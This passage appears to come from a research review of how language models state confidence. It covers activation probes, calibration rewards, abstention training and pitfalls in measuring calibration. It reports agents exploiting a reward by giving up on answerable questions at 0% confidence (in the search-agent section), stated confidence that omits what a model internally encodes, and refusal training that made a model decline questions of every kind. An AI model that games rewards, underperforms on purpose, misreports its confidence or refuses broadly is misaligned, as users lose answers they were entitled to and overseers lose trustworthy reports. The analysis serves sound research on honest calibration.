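The 2026 study *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* did the same for factual questions. Its probe reads the activations of Qwen3-14B between the chain of thought and the answer. The researchers trained the probe only on TriviaQA and tested it on other question sets. On EntityQuestions, the probe had an ECE of 0.014, versus 0.529 for the model's stated confidence, and an AUROC of 0.91 versus 0.81. On NQ-open, its ECE was 0.078 versus 0.436, and its AUROC was 0.83 versus 0.71. So the activations contained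 a good deal of information about whether the answer was correct that the stated confidence left out.

### What the probes pick up

A probe can do well by recognising hard questions. When the researchers compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the Qwen3 probe's AUROC fell to 0.65, no better than counting how often each answer came up. Like P(IK), the probe mostly measures whether the model knows the answer to a question, and it is much weaker at identifying a particular mistake. It also misses firm misconceptions. On multiple-choice questions where the model gave the same wrong answer in all four orders of the options, the probe's average was still 0.67.

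Other controls give mixed results. Word counts often did as well as Ghosh and colleagues' early-layer probes, but *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that the words and lengths of the question and answer hardly predicted whether a model would later endorse its answer (AUROC 0.56). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in the reasoning added little across questions after accounting for question difficulty. But the activations still distinguished between two answers to the same question, so some of the signal concerns the individual attempt.

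Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that overconfidence comes from a failure to read out information the model already has. They fitted one linear probe to accuracy and another to stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, and in Qwen2.5-7B the two directions were almost perpendicular, which means the probes have little in common. That fits their view, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular too, so the result doesn't show that the model has a separate store of self-knowledge.

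Their steering experiment is more informative about stated confidence. Adding different amounts of the confidence direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that pushing Gemma models' activations along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the models abstained.

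A probe can detect a signal that may not affect what the model does. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect a corrupted intermediate step, while stated confidence reflected only whether the final output looked plausible. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to interfere with that signal. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this in a model trained on a number puzzle. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying its answers. This is evidence that the model really checked its own answers, though only on a very narrow task.

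### Why a correctness reward leaves confidence free

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $p$ the chance that it is correct, and $q$ the confidence the model states. The reward is $c$, so its expected value is

$$E[R] = p.$$

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on the stated confidence $q$. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.6 whether $q$ is 10%, 60% or 100%, so the reward never corrects an inaccurate $q$.

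In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and afterwards asked it for its confidence. Its answers were right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly the scores it would get by saying 100% every time. Yet the average probability it gave the tokens of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so those probabilities contained information about which answers were right that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

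### Subtracting the squared error

Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the correctness reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A correct answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. The expected reward is therefore

$$E[R] = p\bigl[1 - (1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the expected reward for any other $q$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If $p$ is 0.6, a model that states 60% earns 0.36 on average, and one that states 90% earns 0.27. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

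The reward needs both the correctness term and the squared-error penalty. A model rewarded only with the negative squared error could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper scoring rule, doesn't work. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then average about −0.31 for its best answer at 30% confidence and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the correctness reward has to be large enough to outweigh the confidence penalty, which is impossible if the penalty has no upper limit, as with the logarithmic one.

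Like a penalty for wrong answers, this reward can't supply information that the model lacks.

In the HotpotQA training, the researchers removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model would often lack evidence. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on six other sets of facts, mathematics, science and common-sense questions:

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
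|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward improved both discrimination (AUROC) and calibration (ECE). The gain in AUROC carried over almost fully to the other datasets, but calibration carried over less well, with ECE rising from 0.03 to 0.21.

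Training with the new reward improved calibration more than analysing uncertainty did. When the researchers told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip this analysis.

The results on mathematics were weaker. The new reward raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, but a separate classifier that read the answers of the correctness-trained model reached 0.78. This classifier was built from the same base model, so it wasn't fully independent, but it had no access to the activations that produced the answer. The trained model's stated confidence therefore didn't reflect some signs of error in its own written solution.

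In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found that training models on their own successful solutions makes them overconfident. Training them to judge their own answers as well improved both accuracy and calibration, and the gains extended to code generation.

### Search agents that give up

Xuan and colleagues trained search agents for better calibration after their pilot study found that search made a small model more confident in its wrong answers. They saw a problem with the reward used by Damani and colleagues, under which a correct answer at 0% confidence earns $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as a wrong answer at 0%. An agent can therefore avoid a penalty by giving a poor answer with 0% confidence. Trying to answer correctly and reporting the true chance of success, $p$, still earns more on average, but only by $p^2$, which is 0.01 when the chance is 10%.

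Qwen2.5-3B's results are consistent with this worry. After training with that reward, its accuracy on NQ was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% for an agent trained only for correctness. Its AUROC was 0.94, but a model can easily get a high AUROC if it gives up on half the questions it could answer, because the resulting wrong answers are easy to identify.

Xuan and colleagues' margin-separated reward gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

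$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl[1 - (1-q)^2\bigr] & \text{if correct} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

They require only that the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be positive, but that isn't enough to make honesty the best policy. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives

$$2\beta_1 p(1-q) - 2\beta_2(1-p)q = 0, \qquad q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)}.$$

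This equals $p$ at every level of confidence only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. If $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, an agent with a 50% chance of being right earns most by saying 67%. With equal weights $\beta$, the formula simplifies to

$$R = (1+\beta)\Bigl[c - \tfrac{\beta}{1+\beta}(q-c)^2\Bigr],$$

which is the earlier reward with a smaller penalty, multiplied by a constant. So the honest version of the margin-separated reward works by giving correctness more weight relative to confidence. Xuan and colleagues also tested the earlier reward with a third of the penalty, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$, and its ECE was often close to that of their own reward.

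In each pair of figures below, the first is for an agent trained only for correctness and the second is for one trained with the margin-separated reward. Both agents searched a local copy of Wikipedia. The training data included NQ but not SimpleQA-verified.

| Model | NQ: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% → 45.5% | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.600 → 0.699 | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
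| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% → 69.3% | 0.363 → 0.238 | 0.563 → 0.637 | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7% → 45.5% | 0.452 → 0.272 | 0.634 → 0.724 | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 |

Accuracy hardly changed in most of these comparisons, so that can't explain the lower ECE, and rescaling confidence alone wouldn't have raised AUROC. The agents were still far from calibrated on NQ.

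Xuan and colleagues then replaced the local documents with a commercial web search service. The agents trained with the new reward remained better calibrated than the others, at about the same accuracy. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved for Qwen2.5-3B but not for Qwen3-4B. The reward also helped an agent that ran code to solve mathematics problems, though its ECE on AIME stayed above 0.5.

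### Separate targets before and after reasoning

CALIBER applies Finlay and colleagues' argument that confidence before reasoning should match the share of attempts that succeed, and that confidence after reasoning should match the outcome of a single attempt. The model states both figures, and each has its own squared-error penalty. The researchers had to train the pre-reasoning confidence alone at first, because all attempts at a question share the same target for it. Its reward therefore varied little between attempts, and the other rewards outweighed it.

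They trained two Cohere models on mathematics only. The table compares confidence after reasoning before and after this training:

| | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
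| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

On GPQA, the 7B model's ECE fell by more than three quarters while its AUROC stayed the same, so training rescaled its confidence without better separating right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, training on mathematics raised the 30B model's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.60 to 0.86, so it must have learned to express information it already had. Some of that information may still be about which questions are hard for everyone.

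The separate targets mainly helped calibration. When the researchers swapped the two targets, ECE got worse in all six tests outside mathematics, but AUROC changed little in most of them. Most of the other calibration rewards produced similar discrimination. The exception was a method in which the model stated its confidence only before reasoning. With this method, the 30B model had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, almost equal to CALIBER's, but an AUROC of only 0.51.

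Reasoning changed the trained 7B model's confidence only slightly. Outside mathematics, confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when the answer was wrong. The model's estimate before reasoning already contained most of what it expressed about its chances of answering correctly.

### Training a model to decline when documents fall short

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, trained two models to answer questions from five retrieved passages or say "I don't know". An answer earns

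$$R_{\text{answer}} = 2c - 1 - 0.5(q - c)^2,$$

where $q$ is the average probability of the generated tokens, not a stated confidence. The reward for declining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question:

$$R_{\text{decline}} = 0.5\,\bigl[2P(\text{accuracy} < 0.5) - 1\bigr].$$

The method estimates this probability from the right and wrong attempts, initially assuming that every accuracy is equally likely. If one attempt was right and five were wrong, the probability is about 94% and the reward for declining is 0.44. If five were right and one was wrong, the reward is −0.44. Training therefore encourages the model to decline only where it usually fails. The refusal training in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, mostly made a model refuse more questions of every kind.

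The published rates for Llama-3-8B on NQ imply the following shares of all questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to decline when unsure | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| After CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

Training removed two-thirds of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by one percentage point. The model's behaviour therefore shows that it can distinguish between its right and wrong answers. Most of the gain remained without the confidence penalty, as the share of given answers that were right fell only from 68.7% to 67.0%.

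ECE fell by 30.8% on average over both models and three question sets, and for Llama on NQ it fell from 0.318 to 0.193. But Zhang and colleagues calculate ECE only over the questions the model answered, and after training the model skipped many that it would have got wrong. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence in the remaining answers rose from about 75% to 88%, so the lower ECE comes from answering easier questions rather than from lower confidence.

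A model trained on TriviaQA gave more right answers than wrong ones on NQ. On HotpotQA, it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, but still did better than the untrained model.

### Predictors outside the agent

The Salesforce study *Agentic Confidence Calibration* leaves the agent unchanged. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, calculates 48 features from the token probabilities in an agent's run, such as how much the probabilities vary within a step, how they change between steps, and how the run starts and ends. A logistic regression, the same formula as the simplest probe, turns these features into a probability of success.

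On SimpleQA, the version of the predictor that keeps only the most useful features had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the agent's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The agent nearly always failed on that benchmark, and the predictor had mainly learned to predict failure.

A transfer test confirms this. A predictor trained on MMLU-Pro, an easier exam, had almost the same AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam as one trained on that exam (0.645 against 0.644), but its ECE was 0.504. It kept its ability to rank but misjudged the success rate, as did the probe that Zhang, Chen and colleagues moved from logic puzzles to AIME. Operators therefore need some graded examples from a new kind of task to recalibrate such a predictor. A predictor trained on seven benchmarks was better calibrated on the held-out GAIA tasks,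 with an ECE of 0.118, though its AUROC was only 0.65.

Whether such a predictor's success counts as the model's own self-knowledge depends on what the model can do without it. A heart monitor can warn of a heart attack from signals in the patient's body even if the patient notices nothing, and a predictor can likewise flag a run in which the agent remains confident. The distinction doesn't matter to an operator who only wants to know which results to check, because the agent and predictor together can be well calibrated, but it does matter if the agent itself has to decide when to stop, ask for help or decline.

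Training can move the outside predictor's knowledge into the model. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the researchers had Qwen3-14B answer TriviaQA questions, replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's estimate, and trained the base version of the model on the edited text. In the best variant, all responses to a question received the same average estimate. The table shows results on the three other question sets, where the trained model states its confidence without a probe:

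| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on the model's actual success rates | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on the probe's estimates | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Recalibration only rescaled the figures, and half the error remained on new questions. The comparison between the last two rows is more surprising, because actual success rates were the more accurate training labels. The researchers' explanation is that the probe's estimates reflect what the model's activations already encode, so the model can learn a general rule for stating them, whereas it would have to memorise the rest of the variation in its success rates question by question. If that is right, the model had much of this self-knowledge before training but did not usually report it. It is reasonable to call the knowledge the model's own,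 since the trained model states it without the probe, but like the probe, the trained model fails to detect mistakes that it makes consistently.

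## Why studies of the same question disagree

Several of the results so far conflict. Reasoning improved calibration in one study and worsened it in another, and giving models documents made them abstain less often in a 2024 study but more often in a 2026 one. Conflicting results may both be correct, because a calibration result applies first to the models and questions that the researchers studied.

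Studies don't use random samples of models or questions. Researchers test the models they can run or afford, and they favour questions that models still get wrong. SimpleQA is an extreme case because, according to Mei and colleagues, its developers included a question only if GPT-4 got it wrong at least once. This kind of selection makes models look overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident if it were scored only on the questions it got wrong, and other models are probably affected too because they make some of the same mistakes.

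### The main studies side by side

In the last column, "better" refers to the measure named beside it.

| Study | Models | Questions | Confidence | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Open, about 32B | Trivia, multiple choice | Stated, ten labels | Reasoning or ordinary model | ECE, Brier, AUROC | Mostly better |
| Zeng and colleagues | Open, 14B, 32B and DeepSeek's largest | Mathematics, science, logic, facts | Stated percentage, refusals | Reasoning or ordinary model | ECE, AUROC, number of refusals | Better on mathematics and science, mixed on facts, fewer refusals |
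| Kirichenko and colleagues | Open, 32B and 70B | Unanswerable questions | Refusals | Reasoning or ordinary model | Abstention recall | Worse |
| Podolak and Verma | One open 32B model | Facts, mathematics | Stated | Some reasoning or none | AUROC | Better |
| Mei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini | Science, facts, general knowledge | Stated number | High or low effort | ECE | Better on GPQA, worse on SimpleQA |
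| Joren and colleagues | Three commercial models from 2024 | Facts | Refusals | Documents or none | Refusal rate | Fewer refusals |
| Thakur and colleagues | 27 models of many sizes | Minecraft | Refusals | Five passages or none | Refusals of unanswerable questions | Better |
| Zhou and colleagues | Open, about 7B | Short facts | Sample agreement, stated number | Irrelevant passages or none | Brier | Agreement worse, stated number better |
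| Chen and colleagues | Nine open and commercial models | Hard web searches | Stated percentage | Better or worse search engine | RMS calibration error | Better for seven |
| Barkan and colleagues | Ten commercial models | 499 coding tasks | Stated during the work | End or start of the work | AUROC | Better for four |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Three commercial models | 100 coding tasks | Stated by a second agent | After or before the work | AUROC, Brier | No reliable gain |
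| Xuan and colleagues | One open 3B model | Facts, mathematics | Stated | Tool or no tool | Confidence in wrong answers | Higher with search, lower with code |

Different measures can explain why studies disagree about how documents affect abstention. Documents can make a model refuse fewer questions overall and still make it better at refusing unanswerable ones.

### Does reasoning improve calibration or worsen it?

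Yoon and colleagues concluded that reasoning models express their confidence better than ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues concluded that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. But Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning with little or no reasoning in open models of about 32 billion parameters, whereas Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less in two commercial models that reasoned at every setting. The studies also differed in their questions, their measures and how they asked for confidence.

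The effect of the confidence format is the easiest to check, because Yoon and colleagues tried three formats: the ten labels with probability ranges in their main prompt, labels without ranges, and a bare number, which is what Mei and colleagues asked for. The table compares the main labels with the bare number for one pair of models:

| Questions | Model | Labels: ECE | Labels: AUROC | Number: ECE | Number: AUROC |
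|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.195 | 0.735 |
| TriviaQA | R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.184 | 0.806 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.297 | 0.720 | 0.374 | 0.672 |
| NonambigQA | R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.195 | 0.749 | 0.380 | 0.770 |

With labels, the reasoning model's ECE was lower by about 0.09 on TriviaQA and 0.10 on NonambigQA. With numbers, the two models' ECE was nearly equal, but the reasoning model's lead in AUROC was much larger. Switching from labels to numbers raised the reasoning model's ECE on TriviaQA by 0.14, more than the difference between the two models with labels. A study that asked for numbers and reported ECE without AUROC, as Mei and colleagues did, would have missed most of the benefit of reasoning for this pair of models.

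The choice of questions probably matters too. Zeng and colleagues tested the same pair of models with percentages. On FreshQA, the reasoning model had a worse ECE (0.483 against 0.438) but a better AUROC (0.769 against 0.732), much like the results with numbers on NonambigQA. On SimpleQA, where Mei and colleagues found that more effort raised ECE, the reasoning model's ECE was worse and its AUROC was no better. The two studies also sampled answers differently, and only Zeng and colleagues left refused questions out of the ECE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions.

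Extra reasoning did not reliably improve calibration when Yoon and colleagues made open models continue after they had finished reasoning. Model size is a less likely explanation for the conflict, because the advantage of reasoning models grew with size in the same study. If that trend continues, larger commercial models should benefit more from reasoning.

No one has tested whether commercial models respond differently to reasoning than open ones do. Mei and colleagues did not test models without reasoning, so their results can't show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini benefited from their first few hundred tokens of reasoning. The two studies are compatible if a little reasoning helps a model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while further reasoning mainly raises its confidence. Calibration on a set of questions would then improve if accuracy rose more than confidence.

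### How the mix of questions changes the result

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer and is right on 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. If 80% of the questions are easy, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, so its ECE is zero. If half are easy, its accuracy is 0.575 and its ECE is 0.225.

Now suppose that reasoning raises the model's accuracy on hard questions to 40% and its confidence in every answer to 90%:

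| Share of easy questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0 → 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.575 → 0.675 | 0.225 → 0.225 |
| 20% | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.45 → 0.39 |

Reasoning could worsen a model's calibration on one set of questions, leave it unchanged on another and improve it on a third, so three teams could study the same model and each correctly report a different effect.

Reporting results by difficulty would resolve the disagreement. Reasoning improves calibration at both levels of difficulty, reducing the model's underconfidence on easy questions from 15 points to 5 and its overconfidence on hard questions from 60 points to 50. ECE still gets worse on the set with the most easy questions because, before reasoning, all the answers in that set were in one confidence bin, where the underconfidence and overconfidence cancelled out exactly. The AUROC is 0.5 both before and after reasoning,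 so the model's confidence never distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones better than chance.

### Prompts and confidence scales

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much a prompt can change a comparison when the answers stay the same. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets and stated their confidence. Kim and Kang then calculated the token probability of each answer with different text in front of it.

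Earlier studies disagree about whether token probabilities or stated confidence is better, and part of the reason may be the text that precedes the answer. When only the question preceded it, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When the prompt that had produced the answer preceded it, the AUROC of token probabilities was 0.757. Which measure was better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only cases with clear statistical support.

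Other choices mattered less. Changing the text before the answer shifted the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between the two types of confidence by 0.287 on average. Using a stricter rule for marking answers correct shifted it by up to 0.181, and estimating calibration error in other ways shifted it by at most 0.027.

Stated confidence also depends on details unrelated to whether an answer is right. When Kim and Kang supplied correct TriviaQA answers, the models' stated confidence was 11 points higher for the dataset's main form of the answer than for another accepted form. The average difference between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one was only 6 points.

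The scale and wording of the request for confidence also affect results. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a 0–20 scale than on the usual 0–100 scale. On their measure, which adjusts for task difficulty, LLaMA-4-Maverick improved from 0.82 to 0.89 and GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, rewording the request for confidence changed stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer did.

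Larger models may be less sensitive to small changes in wording. *Look It Up* (2025) used two wordings to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search. But the wordings were very similar, and the correlation would be perfect even if one wording added ten points to every score, which could change ECE by 0.10.

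### Binning and small samples

A perfectly calibrated model almost always has a measured ECE above zero, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out. Chance puts the share of correct answers in each bin a little above or below the model's confidence, and ECE counts both gaps as errors. If such a model gives 100 answers, 20 at each of five confidence levels from 50% to 90%, its expected ECE is about 0.08. With 1,000 answers, it is still about 0.02. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, this upward bias becomes negligible in large samples if there are few bins relative to the number of answers.

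*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect in a real model, using 100 random subsets of each size from a 771-item test of gender bias. DeepSeek-8B's average ECE was 0.263 on subsets of 50 items and 0.240 on subsets of 500. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, partly because subsets of 500 out of 771 overlap heavily. Two subsets of 50 would typically differ by about 0.04 by chance, so a small study can easily find a difference of that size between two prompts that work equally well.

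### Graders and answer length

Many studies use a language model to decide which answers are correct. If the true accuracy is $a$, the grader accepts a share $s$ of right answers and it rejects a share $r$ of wrong ones, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = sa + (1-r)(1-a).$$

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. The measured accuracy is 19% + 8% = 27%. If the model always stated 27% confidence, it would appear perfectly calibrated, although it is 7 points overconfident. Wrongly accepted answers inflate measured accuracy most on hard questions, where more answers are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's two rates from a sample of answers that people have also graded, so that the measured accuracy can be corrected.

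The correction can mislead if a grader treats two models differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same rates for both models can then make the worse one look better, with high apparent certainty. This could affect comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones if a grader accepts wrong answers from one group more often.

Answer length can distort AUROC. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and some automatic graders that count shared words tend to mark long answers wrong. With such a grader, a method that gives long answers low confidence appears to detect mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence methods under seven ways of grading. Counting an answer's tokens or characters did about as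 well as real confidence methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under language-model graders, which agreed best with people.

The researchers prove that grading errors don't favour any method if they are unrelated to confidence, but bias the comparison if they are related to it. They therefore recommend using language models as graders, but warn against using the same model to both grade answers and estimate confidence.

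Length causes a similar problem with agents. In recorded runs from three simulated environments, Hathidara predicted success from step number and output length alone, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. The confidence of an agent trained to predict its own success had a higher AUROC in only one of the three. With the effects of step number and length removed, the trained agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training. Training had therefore added a real signal, but the uncorrected scores were a poor measure of its size.

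### Ageing models and broad claims

The models tested in a study may be out of date by the time it is published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median age of the tested models at publication was 474 days, and 69% of the 2026 publications tested models that were at least a year old. The newest model that Mei and colleagues tested was 13 months old at the time of the conference in March 2026.

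Age doesn't make a result wrong. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, distinguishes measurements of what a past system did from claims about what systems can do now. Yoon and colleagues' experiment, which removed alternatives from the reasoning, may still reveal something about how reasoning affects confidence. A finding that models are generally overconfident goes out of date faster, since Kirgis found that some recent models are underconfident. A prompt that tells a model to doubt itself could help an older model but harm a newer one.

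Authors often claim more than they tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation generalise from particular models to "AI" as a whole, and finds that this is becoming more common. In calibration research, for example, Hiremath and Hiremath write in their title that reasoning budgets "Induce Overconfidence in Large Language Models", but overconfidence roughly halved in the one small model they tested at different budgets. They are much more careful in the text, where they call some of the evidence illustrative.

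Yoon and colleagues write that their findings hold in all the alternative setups they tried. But when they asked models to state their confidence as a number, the reasoning model's expected calibration error (ECE) on NonambigQA was no lower than the non-reasoning model's in three of the four pairs. Mei and colleagues also leave a relevant result out of their abstract, which doesn't mention the average improvement in calibration.

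Readers and retrieval agents that see only abstracts will miss such details. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strong the claims were in different parts of research articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in discussion sections.

### What a general claim would need

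To support a general claim about reasoning, retrieval or tools, researchers need to ask a model the same questions with and without the feature being tested. They need to compare confidence on the questions the model answered in both conditions, and report separate results for refusals and for questions it answered in only one.

Researchers should report accuracy, average confidence, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score together, because a change can show up in one and not in another. To check whether the result depends on the prompt, they could repeat the test with at least one other confidence format and publish the exact wording.

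Studies that break down results by difficulty need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the answers being scored. Researchers could use other models' success rates or separate earlier attempts by the same model.

Studies should report an uncertainty interval for each difference between conditions, calculated by comparing the conditions question by question, and they need many questions to make that interval narrow. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, 100 coding tasks gave an interval of about ±0.15 for Claude Opus 4.5's AUROC. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing the interval to ±0.03 would take about 2,500 tasks with a similar success rate.

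A result has to hold for current models from several developers. To address the disagreement about reasoning, researchers could test each model at four levels of reasoning, from none to high effort, on both factual and scientific questions. They could ask for confidence as labels in one run and as numbers in another to see whether the format changes the result. Publishing the questions, prompts and code would let others repeat the test on each new generation of models.
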